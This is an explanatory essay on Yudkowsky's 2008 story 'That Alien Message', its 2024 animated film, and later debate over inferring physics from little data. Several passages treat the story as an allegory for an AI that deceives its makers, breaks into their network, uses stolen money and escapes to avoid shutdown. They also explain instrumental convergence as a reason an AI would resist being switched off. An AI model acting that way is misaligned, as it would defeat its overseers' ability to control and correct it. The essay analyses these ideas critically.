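# "That Alien Message": Rational Animations' film of Eliezer Yudkowsky's story

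## The 2008 story and what it argues

The YouTube channel Rational Animations released its animated film *That Alien Message* on 7 September 2024. In the film, a civilisation of clever people works out from a few images that slower, less intelligent aliens are simulating it, and then escapes. According to the channel's announcement, Arthur Frost adapted the script from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story of the same name, and Yudkowsky reviewed the adaptation.

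Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a long-time researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI from harming people. In the spring of 2008 he was writing almost daily for Overcoming Bias, a blog on rationality and human error to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed. He posted *That Alien Message* (2008) there on 22 May. The story belongs to the Sequences, his long collection of posts on the science and philosophy of human rationality. It appears in the Quantum Physics Sequence, at a point where he turns from physics to scientific method. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) includes a lightly edited version in its part on science and rationality.

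The day before, in *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky had asked how Albert Einstein arrived at general relativity, the theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, with almost no relevant data. One known anomaly, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, was relevant, but by Yudkowsky's account Einstein used it only as a final check. Instead, he looked at the known laws of physics, noticed what kind of laws they were, and asked what law of gravity would fit with them. Yudkowsky thought this was a great feat by the ordinary standards of science, but in the story he compares Einstein with a harsher standard, the most that any mind could infer from the same evidence.

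### The plot

The story takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale. One person in a thousand there is a potential Einstein, compared with Yudkowsky's guess of one in a million, or about six thousand living people, in the real world. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star every 1.005 seconds, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, but the changes are perfectly timed when seen from Earth and slightly off when seen through telescopes in high orbit, so whatever is causing them has aimed them at this planet. People write the sequence down as ones and zeros and try to decode it.

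They first notice how repetitive the message is. The second block of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, whereas two random blocks would differ in about 16. Each block also divides into four groups of eight. From the 16,385th bit, the message approximately repeats itself. A photograph read out dot by dot would show the same kind of repetition, since each dot resembles the one beside it and each row resembles the row above. If the message is an image, each dot takes 32 bits, perhaps four colours of eight bits each, and each row has 512 dots. A row therefore holds 512 × 32 = 16,384 bits and takes about 4.6 hours to arrive. The stars stop after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, which take about 49 days. One complete image of this kind is a Grid, and at half a megabyte it is smaller than most photographs on a phone.

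It is also an odd photograph, because dots side by side agree more closely than dots one above the other, which would not happen in an ordinary flat picture on a symmetrical grid. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the Grid is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit what everyone has already seen, teachers occasionally show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never looked at the data, and test how well their models predict the other 224. The students reinvent both theories and find nothing better. Other researchers have built complicated models that fit the whole Grid closely, but everyone regards those as probably worthless.

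Ten years later a second Grid arrives. Within 128 bits it is plain that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, and that no leading version of the automaton theory predicted anything like it. Physicists now look for laws of motion. One group shuts itself away with the first 32 rows, produces equations that its members find elegant, and does well on the remaining rows. The third Grid, after another decade, forces a large correction, because two snapshots give a speed and it takes three to show a change of speed. The fourth adds little. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the physicists expect. (Whenever anyone in this world tries to build a powerful AI, the hardware melts. Yudkowsky admits that he put this in so that there would still be human beings around after seventy years.)

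Here Yudkowsky breaks off for an essay, then resumes the plot millennia later. By then the frames show tentacled creatures moving objects and making signs, trying to teach humanity to say "rock". People infer that the aliens are not very bright and that their Einsteins might match human undergraduates. They also infer that the aliens' physics allows enormously powerful computers, one of which is probably running the human universe. Because such powerful and foolish beings could switch that universe off, humanity decides to pretend to be stupid. It also decides not to hunt for bugs in the simulation, in case it crashes.

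A million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. Most people lie frozen while a crew of nine geniuses keeps watch, generation after generation. When the channel opens, the crew studies the aliens' psychology, persuades them to connect it to their computer network, breaks in, and reads their physics papers. It then uses a false story and stolen money to get an alien to assemble the first of a series of microscopic machines, which let humanity act physically in the outer world. From the first flicker, everything takes three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything, and half a billion years for humanity.

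### The falling apple

Midway through the story, Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of his senses. He writes that a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every intellectual task, would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a blade of grass bending under its own weight.

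Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would have general relativity "under direct consideration", not that it would believe the theory. It might still favour Newton's account of gravity. The third frame matters because, like the third Grid, it is the first from which an observer can measure acceleration.

Earlier that month Yudkowsky had sketched how an observer could get from a falling apple to Einstein. The observer notices that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, invents calculus, and generalises to Newton's laws. Those laws have bodies pulling on each other across empty space, so the observer looks for a version in which influences travel from place to place, supposes that they have a top speed, and arrives at relativity as a hypothesis worth testing. In the story he adds that people can develop the mathematics before they have the data. Bernhard Riemann worked out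 the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it, and people who had never seen anything accelerate would still have invented calculus for other purposes, such as finding the best value of some quantity.

Volunteers reposted the Sequences on the discussion site LessWrong in 2012, with a more modest summary of this story. In *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, the team of cryptographers and physicists deduces something on the order of Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two. That is much easier to accept than the deduction of general relativity, which critics of the story have singled out for attack.

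### Priors, updates and the ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky calls his superintelligence "Bayesian", after a rule for revising beliefs known as Bayesian updating. A reasoner begins with a prior, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence at hand. When evidence comes in, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Hypotheses that made the evidence more likely gain probability relative to the others.

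Suppose that, before seeing the first two blocks of starlight, an astronomer thinks the bits are 100 times more likely to be coin flips than a structured signal. Two blocks of 32 coin flips differ in 7 places or fewer about once in 950 tries. Suppose too that a structured signal would produce a match this close half the time. The observation is then about 475 times more likely if the bits are structured than if they are random. A little over a minute of data therefore moves the odds from 100 to 1 against structure to nearly 5 to 1 in favour.

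Bayes' rule does not supply the hypotheses or their priors. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, supplies both. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the data. A program that is *L* bits long starts with weight 2^(−*L*), so a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. As the data arrive, the reasoner discards every program whose output disagrees with them. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 with the total weight of those that print a 0. No machine can carry out this procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce any output.

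General relativity matters here because its equations are short compared with a description of everything they govern. Yudkowsky remarks that the physics of our universe is "not that complicated in an absolute sense", and a reasoner that prefers short programs would consider such a theory early. To show how much the ideal reasoner could extract, he imagines someone with infinite computing power who simulates every universe with simple physics and picks out those that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the order observed. That person can then learn about the senders from anything in the message that correlates even slightly with the senders' world, including which star flickers next.

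### The bound on what one bit can do

People sometimes told Yudkowsky that there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, and says the limit is that one more bit cannot be *expected* to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

The word "expected" is essential, because a single bit can eliminate far more than half. Take eight equally likely hypotheses, of which one predicts that the next bit will be 1 and seven predict 0. If a 1 arrives, seven hypotheses fall at once, and with them 7/8 of the probability. But the reasoner has only a 1/8 chance of seeing that. With a chance of 7/8 a 0 arrives, and it eliminates only the one dissenter, or 1/8 of the probability. The expected share is

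1/8 × 7/8 + 7/8 × 1/8 = 2 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/32, or about 22%.

More generally, if the hypotheses that predict a 1 hold a total probability *p*, the expected share eliminated is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is largest, at one half, when *p* is one half, so the most useful question is one that splits the live hypotheses evenly by probability. A lopsided question has a small chance of eliminating a large share, but it eliminates less on average.

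A limit of one halving per bit is very generous. Three well-chosen bits can single out one hypothesis among eight, and 22 can single out one among 4,194,304, which is also the number of bits in a Grid. If every bit in a Grid halved the remaining hypotheses, the Grid could single out one hypothesis even if the number of hypotheses were more than a million digits long. Real data fall well short of that, for two reasons that Yudkowsky himself gives. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and the Grids are very repetitive. A bit also gives no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner thinks possible.

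Reasoners also differ in how much of each bit they use. One who eliminates half the remaining hypotheses with each bit needs about 30 bits to narrow a billion hypotheses to one, while one who eliminates only a quarter needs about 72. Yudkowsky thinks humans do far worse than either. He also thinks that people who cite the limit go from knowing it exists to assuming it must be near the scale they are used to. He points out that a supernova's power output is limited too, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

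This argument is a sound reply to anyone reassured by the mere existence of a limit. It shows less about what a physical machine could do, because the ideal reasoner that comes near the limit has infinite computing power, while a real one must find good hypotheses without trying them all. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that no mind, even a superintelligent one, will come remotely close to full efficiency.

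### Better inference and more time

Yudkowsky explained the next day, in *My Childhood Role Model*, why he used a planet of physicists to tell a story about a machine. If he had described a superintelligence in a box with a webcam, he wrote, readers would have wondered how it could know what a two-dimensional picture was. They would have imagined a ghost that knows only what someone has told it, and would not have applied even their own ingenuity to a grid of bits. They do apply it when the heroes are human. In the same post, he attacks the habit of placing Einstein at the far end of the scale of intelligence. He puts Einstein and the village idiot almost side by side, a little beyond the chimpanzee, on a scale that extends far past them both.

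In the story's analogy, humanity stands for an AI and the aliens for its makers. The simulated universe stands for the computer the AI runs on, the Grids for the data its makers choose to feed it, and the lesson about rocks for their attempt to teach it.

The humans' first advantage is better inference. The aliens assume that the humans know little because they have seen little, so they start their lessons with "rock" long after the humans have worked out most of the aliens' physics. The makers of an AI would repeat this mistake if they limited its data and judged what it knew by how much they had given it.

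The humans' second advantage is time. They live through half a billion years in three alien days, which makes them about sixty billion times as fast as the aliens. One alien second is some 1,900 years for them, and the ten years between Grids take about five thousandths of an alien second. Yudkowsky offers no argument that a real AI would outpace its makers by so much, but a far smaller ratio would still leave them in difficulty. If they check every message from an AI and pause for a minute to consider each one, the AI can use that minute to prepare its next reply. At the story's rate, it would have more than a hundred thousand years.

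## Can so much be inferred from so little? Arguments and tests since 2009

Most of the argument about the story has concerned inference, particularly from the falling apple, because speed doesn't help a mind that can't learn much from what it sees. Will Pearson, a reader, asked for a proof of concept in a comment on the original post, and in 2009 a LessWrong contributor thought one had arrived.

### The Cornell machine

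Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University had written a program that searches for physical laws. They gave it measurements of simple moving devices, such as a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), and it looked for combinations of those measurements that stay constant while the device moves. It found them far faster than a person could by hand. The contributor admitted that the program was no superintelligence and that the team had picked devices that were easy to analyse. But the contributor argued that if such a simple program already beat people at one narrow task in physics, people should expect much more from a far greater mind.

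Another member, Silas Barta, replied that the researchers had done most of the thinking. They had reduced a visual scene to a few positions and velocities, used heavy parts and short runs so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for constant quantities. Barta compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and then marvelling when it finds the last one. Under the bound on deduction, 89 bits are enough to cut 2⁹⁰ equally likely hypotheses down to two.

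Yudkowsky agreed with Barta. He wrote that the Cornell result did not support what he had said about a superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The same objection applies to most of the later tests, because people supplied part of the answer in advance, sometimes without noticing.

### Mock alien messages

The dispute resumed in June 2022 in a LessWrong thread about whether intelligence is "magical". One participant recalled the story's example of inferring physics from a falling apple and thought it close to nonsense. Another thought the feat barely superhuman. A patient programmer, this participant suggested, might begin by noticing that the data form a grid with three values in each cell, then test whether a three-dimensional scene with a light source would explain them, and then study the coloured fringes that a lens leaves around edges. Critics answered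 that these steps look easy only to someone who already knows about cameras and sunlight.

One of the critics also distinguished a file's structure from its meaning. Four bytes that change slowly might be a temperature, a distance, or a raw reading that makes sense only with the sensor's calibration table, and more data of the same kind may never be enough to tell which. People who decode an unknown file format usually have software that reads or writes it, so they can change one thing and see what happens, whereas the humans in the story can only wait for the next Grid.

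To get some evidence, another member ran a contest, posting a file supposedly sent by a friend at NASA and giving readers two weeks to work out together what process had produced it. The file held 2,095 64-bit numbers, about a thirtieth of the data in a Grid.

As in the story, the solvers began by looking for repetition. A pattern recurred every eight bytes, which suggested units of 64 bits. One solver read each unit as a double-precision floating-point number, a standard computer format for fractions. Every value then fell between −4 and 4.2, and the file began with short decimals, the first three being 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5.

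Some of the numbers that follow are half of an earlier one, and some are next to their own negative. A solver used clues like these to find the rule. The program reads a list from the front and appends new numbers to the end. If the next two unread numbers, *a* and *b*, are both between −2 and 2, it appends *ab* + 1, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, and moves forward two places. Otherwise it appends half of *a* and moves forward one place. For instance, −0.5 and 0.65 produce 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The solver's own program reproduced the file exactly, two days after the contest began.

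The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but thought the puzzle was a little too easy. The number format was familiar, and the file recorded every step of the process. A photograph, by contrast, records a tiny part of a much larger world.

The organiser then posted a harder puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. The program behind it was about as long and complex as the solution to the first puzzle. It used only basic operations such as whole-number arithmetic, but took nearly ten minutes to run. The organiser set it partly to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs, and would have been shocked if anyone had solved it. By May 2024 nobody had posted a solution under the post. This is weak evidence that the puzzle was hard because, as one commenter pointed out, many likely solvers had just spent their effort on the first one.

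Still, the harder puzzle shows a gap in the story's argument. Solomonoff induction favours a short program however long that program takes to run or to find. A solver with limited computing power has to find the program first, and knowing that it is short may not help much. For example, a cryptographic random-number generator can be a short program, but the organiser noted that its output would be nearly impossible to decode.

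A sceptic from the same dispute tried hiding a picture. *Eavesdropping on Aliens* presented a supposed radio transmission of 16,800,688 bits, about four Grids, in an invented format. Each group of seven bits contained six bits of data and one for detecting errors, and four groups made one brightness value. A solver opened the file in an ordinary image editor, tried different layouts, and recognised a crystal of bismuth within about an hour and a half, while still misunderstanding the format. The sceptic had not expected a wrong reading to show a recognisable picture, and called this a crucial mistake.

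This is good evidence for the first stage of the story, in which people realise that the starlight encodes an image. Neighbouring dots can still resemble each other after a strange encoding. But the solver recognised bismuth because they already knew what it looks like. The file also contained traces of JPEG, a common human format for compressing photographs, and the solver thought the data far too human to pass for an alien's.

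*Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes a much larger test that Heller, an astronomer, had run in 2016. He posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook and asked six questions about the imaginary senders, such as their height and lifespan. The length is the product of three prime numbers, 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven pages, each 359 dots wide and 757 high. One page shows counting in binary and another lists prime numbers, so readers can learn the notation before they reach the pictures.

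The first solutions came the next day. After about five weeks Heller had received 305 replies, of which 66 were correct. Some replies were questions, requests for hints or insults, so the 22% share of correct replies is not a success rate. About half of the correct solvers worked independently, and the others had help from public discussions and spoilers.

Heller acknowledged that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because it would need two civilisations that had developed their astronomy separately. He and his solvers shared binary numbers, prime numbers, flat pictures and the habit of arranging dots in rows. Such habits are hard to escape. Daniela de Paulis, an artist who led the making of another mock message, told Scientific American that dismantling her team's "Western-centric thinking" was very heavy work. Puzzles made by humans for humans can show that people are good at finding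 structure in unfamiliar data, but not how well they would do without the shared background. None of these puzzles asked anyone to discover an unknown law of physics.

### Two apples on a webcam

The most detailed criticism of the falling-apple passage came in 2023 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who later commented on the film. For the sake of argument, titotal granted that a superintelligence could decode the images and do any mathematics it needed. It might work out from two frames that the apple is a solid object turning in three-dimensional space, and from three that objects can accelerate. But once it was confident that apples fall with constant acceleration, titotal argued, a twenty-first frame would add almost nothing to the first twenty.

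Newton's law of gravity says that all masses attract one another, but a video of two falling apples shows nothing of the kind. Both apples accelerate downwards at the same rate, and neither moves visibly towards the other. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The figure in titotal's post is more than ten times too small, apparently because it leaves out this division, but the post's conclusion still holds. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 billionths of a metre, roughly the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. Three frames from a 30-frame-per-second webcam span a fifteenth of a second, in which each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of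 one atom. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times the gravitational attraction between the two apples.

The frames show a downward acceleration, but many things could cause it. The ground might pull on every object with a force unrelated to mass, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so titotal argues that a reasoner that prefers simple explanations should rank it low. Even a reasoner that suspected attraction between masses could not tell from webcam frames whether the force falls off with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all.

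The spaceship, though, is an awkward example for titotal's case. Einstein started toward general relativity from the idea that someone in a closed, accelerating box could not tell the acceleration from gravity. A machine that listed the spaceship among its hypotheses would have one of Einstein's starting points, even without evidence for his theory.

The machine would lack a way to isolate one influence from the rest. To measure the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a delicate balance and a closed case to keep out moving air. In titotal's view, a superintelligence could discover the laws of physics much faster than humanity did from the same information, but would still need the experiments. titotal ends the post by admitting that few people will be reassured by the limits of an AI that has seen only two frames, since no real AI would have so little information.

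### Short laws and long explanations

Some readers replied that titotal had attacked a stronger claim than Yudkowsky had made. titotal took him to mean that the machine would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent probability after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. Yudkowsky had said only that the machine would consider relativity as a hypothesis. titotal had anticipated this reply and argued that writing down the equations is no achievement unless the frames make them useful.

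The weaker reading is easier to defend, but it makes the apple less important as evidence. Evidence changes the odds between two theories only where their predictions differ. Near the ground, relativity changes Newton's prediction for a falling apple by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record, so three frames would leave the prior odds between the two theories almost exactly unchanged. An ideal reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory from the start, which makes the claim close to trivial for it. For a physical machine, the question is what would lead it to consider relativity among all the theories it might try.

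One commenter appealed to mathematical elegance, arguing that a mind thoroughly familiar with the geometry of curved spaces might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's, or simpler. Another noted that Leibniz had objected to Newton's absolute space on grounds that sound rather like Einstein's, without needing much data. titotal conceded that relativity may well be the simpler choice for someone who knows what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. A machine with three pictures of an apple would not have that knowledge. The first commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim itself.

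Other defenders counted bits. One guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into a program of less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. If so, the images hold thousands of times as much data as it takes to specify the laws.

The reply was that the laws of physics alone do not predict a picture. A program that prints the pixels must also specify a planet of a certain size, the apples growing on it, where the camera stands, and how the camera turns light into numbers. This extra description could be far longer than the laws. Solomonoff induction penalises every bit equally, so it might prefer a world with more complicated physics if that world needed a shorter description of how the physics produces the pixels. The defender thought that a megabyte might cover the extra description, but nobody in the exchange calculated its length.

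So the argument depends on whether a deep theory saves more bits than it takes to state. A theory that explains the apple's colour, the shadows and the bending grass together can replace many separate descriptions. But if the picture is too small or too noisy, a rough description of how things look takes fewer bits.

The bismuth puzzle offers a modest test. The commenter whose claims had prompted it expected that the best compressed version of such a file would consist of a model of the scene plus a list of corrections. The solver compressed the main data to 712,439 bytes with a method built for this particular image. A general-purpose compressor, applied after the solver had worked out the format, reduced it to 713,248. Neither version contained a model of the crystal. The solver thought that a three-dimensional model might save more space than it took up if there were dozens or hundreds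 of photographs from different angles, but not with one. Random noise that the maker had added to the picture accounted for most of the compressed size, and no superintelligence took part. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that the shortest practical description of a single image will reveal the world that produced it.

titotal had also played a trick on readers. The apple and the grass in the post were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so no correct deduction could have found either theory at work in them. Some readers answered that a picture still carries evidence about whoever made it. A powerful enough reasoner could ask which kinds of universe produce beings who draw apples. Yudkowsky's imagined reasoner with infinite computing power does something similar, but no physical machine could search in that way.

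### Einstein tests for AI

By 2026 researchers could test a version of the question on actual AI systems. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposed judging superintelligence by creative insights on the scale of relativity. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, The Asia Business Daily). He would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

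This is a much easier task than the one in the story, because a machine trained on the science of 1911 would already have Newton's laws, electromagnetism, special relativity and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. If it passed, it would only have matched Einstein, and Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his evidence inefficiently. A failure would show a limit of that machine, but not what a better one could do.

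Early attempts have mostly failed. *Can AI achieve an "Einstein-style" scientific breakthrough?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on several of them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on text from before 1900 and gave it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually just imitated the language of its sources, even when Hla supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model with a cutoff of 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some of their historical texts carried the wrong dates or contained later material, so a success in such a test might come from information written after the cutoff. Failures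 are also hard to interpret, because a model restricted to old texts has far less training data than a leading one.

A study of planetary orbits by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues comes closer to the situation of the story's physicists with their Grids. They trained a model on many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws, then tested whether it had found the law of gravity. The model had learned to predict the planets' paths, but according to Zhang it produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong.

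The data here were plentiful and the law was short, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure. The prior is the more likely cause. Solomonoff induction favours one short law that covers every case, while the training rewarded accurate predictions, which a patchwork of local rules could produce. The Cornell program did find real laws, because its makers had designed it to look for compact equations. Both results suggest that a machine needs a strong bias towards simple, general laws to infer physics from data of this kind. Neither rules out a future machine with that bias.

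In *LLMs can't jump*, the DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) argues that such a preference would still not be enough. He agrees with Yudkowsky that Einstein had very little data. But if discovery meant finding the shortest description of the observations, he reasons, Einstein would have had too few observations to describe. Einstein needed a leap from experience to new axioms. Zahavy thinks that a large language model, an AI trained to predict text, could prove theorems from Einstein's assumptions but could not make the leap to them. He suggests that AI will need simulations of the physical world to do that. His argument concerns one kind of machine, and he supports it with a historical case rather than an experiment.

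AI has made much faster progress in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made some 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced new abstractions on a small scale, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. In December, Kenneth Chang (2026) wrote in The New York Times that AI had revolutionised parts of mathematics but not physics. Yudkowsky remarks that Riemann had the geometry ready before Einstein needed it. An AI might well do the same, since a proof needs no observations. But to learn that its own world uses that geometry, it would need observations that a falling apple on a webcam does not provide.

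## The 2024 film and how it retells the story

Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini founded the YouTube channel Rational Animations in February 2021. That May, Ascani, who posts online as Writer, set out his plans for it in *Introducing Rational Animations* (2021). He wanted to introduce a broader audience to rationality and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He wrote the scripts himself and narrated the first videos, which covered subjects such as Bitcoin and the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. He also hoped to animate some of LessWrong's best "historic" posts.

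AI safety became a strong focus as the channel grew. When Ascani advertised for another writer in *Rational Animations is looking for an AI Safety scriptwriter* (2023), he was the only one of the channel's two regular writers who worked on the subject. *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit and is looking*, his later call for board members, describes Rational Animations as a fully remote nonprofit studio. In the months before the film came out, Writer announced videos about fates worse than extinction and about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network.

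The studio had also adapted several of Yudkowsky's other texts, usually changing almost nothing. The narration of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a story about beings who care only about making heaps of the right size, is a word-for-word reading. For *The Parable of the Dagger*, Ascani deleted little more than "said" and "replied", and felt uneasy even about that.

Arthur Frost rewrote Yudkowsky's story for the film. The original would have been hard to film as written because about a quarter of it is an essay on inference, with no events to animate. Rational Animations posted the full script on LessWrong along with the film.

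The film lasts about twelve minutes. The channel's regular narrator is Rob Miles, who also makes his own videos about AI safety. In *electroswing's Shortform*, one viewer wants the channel to hide or remake the old videos he doesn't narrate. Judging by the lines in a time-stamped summary of *That Alien Message*, the narration follows the posted script almost word for word. The pictures may differ more, because the script's stage directions, several of them hedged with "probably" or "perhaps", record what the makers had in mind before the animators drew anything.

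### Decoding without the arithmetic

Frost opens with Einstein out on a hill with a friend as the stars begin to flicker. People in this world are "a fair bit smarter" than us, and the narrator doesn't explain why. Frost leaves out the original story's gene selection, average IQ of 140 and calculus lessons for eleven-year-olds. The argument doesn't need them, because it depends on how clever these people are, not on how they became so.

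The film adds two jokes to the story. The narrator says that everyone panics, then takes it back, saying they are smarter than that and so they get to work. Ten years later he claims that the world has forgotten about the stars, and takes that back too. Both jokes begin with what an audience expects from a film about aliens, then show a society that keeps working on the problem. Yudkowsky makes the same point in the story by describing the research at length.

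The film keeps most of the numbers that describe the signal, including the 1.005 seconds between flickers, the groups of 32 bits and the 16,384 bits in a row. Frost drops the numbers that let a reader check the reasoning. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky reports how many bits differ between neighbouring blocks, so readers can see that the match is too close to be chance. In the film, people just notice "some obvious patterns". The stage directions suggest that the pictures were meant to show the match instead. One specifies a slow zoom out from the first row of code to the second, with only a few differences between them, which would show the repetition faster than a count of bits.

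Frost also keeps a technical detail from the story in simplified form. In the story, the researchers find that neighbouring dots match best if each group of eight bits stands for a whole number between −64 and 191. Humans would normally read such a group as a number from 0 to 255. Yudkowsky doesn't spell out the aliens' system, but one that fits would read our 192 to 255 as −64 to −1. The patterns we call 255 and 0 would then be neighbours, −1 and 0, so a gentle change of shade between them would no longer look like a jump from one end of the scale to the other. The film leaves out the numbers and explains the step with a remark that the aliens "do binary slightly differently to us", after which the static starts to look like smooth gradients.

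The film handles the step to five dimensions less well. In the story, the mismatch between rows and columns gives the physicists a reason to suspect an unusual space, because the difference between two dots should depend only on the distance between them, √(*h*² + *v*²), where *h* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical separations. Frost's scientists ask whether the Grid has any symmetry, but the narrator never reports an answer. They wonder whether the senders live in a different reality, and ten years later one of their two main theories involves a space with five dimensions. The film gives skeptical viewers no clue how the scientists could learn this from a picture.

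Frost has some people in the film object that humanity took thousands of years to work out its own physics, so nobody could infer another universe's from half a picture. The physicists reply that if a theory better predicts the next part of the data, it will probably keep predicting better. The narrator adds that Einstein had to wait years for a solar eclipse to test general relativity, and that he used mathematics invented a hundred years earlier. The gap was closer to sixty years if the narrator means Riemann's geometry.

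This is a good short account of why prediction matters, but Frost leaves out the warning that went with it in the story. In the film, the government still pays bright students to guess the rest of the Grid from its first 32 rows, but Frost omits the worthless models that fit the whole Grid, so it is less obvious why the students mustn't see the rest before they guess.

### What the old tell the young

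Forty years after the first flicker, the students have become ageing teachers, and children ask them how anyone could have learned so much from four images. This scene replaces Yudkowsky's essay, and the film omits the falling apple, the claim about general relativity and any mention of Solomonoff induction.

The teachers give three of the essay's answers in plainer words. Much of the mathematics already existed, some of it developed with no use in mind. The four Grids contained about sixteen million bits. People also assumed from the start that the patterns behind the data would tend to be simple, as they are in our world. This assumption is all the film keeps of Solomonoff induction. It is probably the part most worth keeping for a general audience, since sixteen million bits would be of little use to someone with no reason to prefer one explanation over another that fitted equally well.

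Dropping the apple helps the film a good deal. Critics had attacked that passage more than any other, and without it Frost needs to defend only what a planet of geniuses might do in forty years, a milder claim than what a machine might do in three frames. But the children describe the result as "practically the entire physics of another universe". This goes further than the story, where the physicists' equations at first don't seem to be enough to make a universe. A few minutes later the narrator admits that people still don't fully understand how the aliens' universe works.

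The teachers also mistakenly tell the children that every bit can "at most halve your uncertainty", leaving out Yudkowsky's word "expected". The omission hardly matters for the argument, because over sixteen million bits the rare surprises average out against the many bits from which people learn little.

A second, more important omission is that the teachers count all sixteen million bits without allowing for compression, although the film has already shown how repetitive the Grids are. The bismuth file was almost exactly as long as four Grids, and its solver compressed the main data to about a third of that length. Four Grids might compress to more or less than a third, but sixteen million bits is the most information they could contain, and the children hear it as the actual amount.

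### A reason to escape

Along with the essay, Frost cut the passage in which Yudkowsky turns from the physicists to a superintelligence. He also cut the computers that melt whenever someone tries to build a powerful AI. They explained why a planet of geniuses goes a million years without building one, which most viewers won't wonder about. But together, the cuts remove AI from the script entirely.

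The channel's announcement does not mention it either. This was a change from its film of Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence*, where the channel explained in a pinned comment that a powerful AI would not necessarily share human values and that this was a cause for concern. People who know where the text of *That Alien Message* comes from can easily find the parallel. An online bibliography describes the film as illustrating the advantages that superintelligences could have even under tight constraints. Someone who sees only the film could enjoy it as science fiction about clever people and dim aliens without noticing the parallel. But leaving AI out serves Yudkowsky's original purpose in choosing human heroes, because viewers who have spent ten minutes on the prisoners' side as they plan their escape may be more willing to believe that a machine could plan one.

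Frost's most important addition is a clear motive for escaping. In the story, the humans consider the aliens' power and stupidity "a dangerous combination" and plan how to persuade the aliens to let them out, but Yudkowsky says little about why they want to leave. In the film, the narrator says that the aliens could shut the simulation down on purpose, and that people are in danger as long as they live in it and need to get out.

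This brings in an argument about AI that the story barely touches. The story explains how a mind in a box could get out, and the film also explains why it might try. A machine has a reason to resist being switched off if it has a goal that it can't achieve once it is off, even if it doesn't hate its makers or value its own existence. This applies whether it was built to sort pebbles or to cure a disease. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation.

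However, the film makes its case too easily. People value living for its own sake, so viewers don't ask why the humans object to being deleted. An AI's wish to keep running would have to come from the goals its training gave it and from an understanding that its makers could stop it. The film gives no reason to think a real system would have both. It also makes the escape look like self-defence. Viewers side with the humans, who represent the AI, and little prompts them to think about what happens to the aliens.

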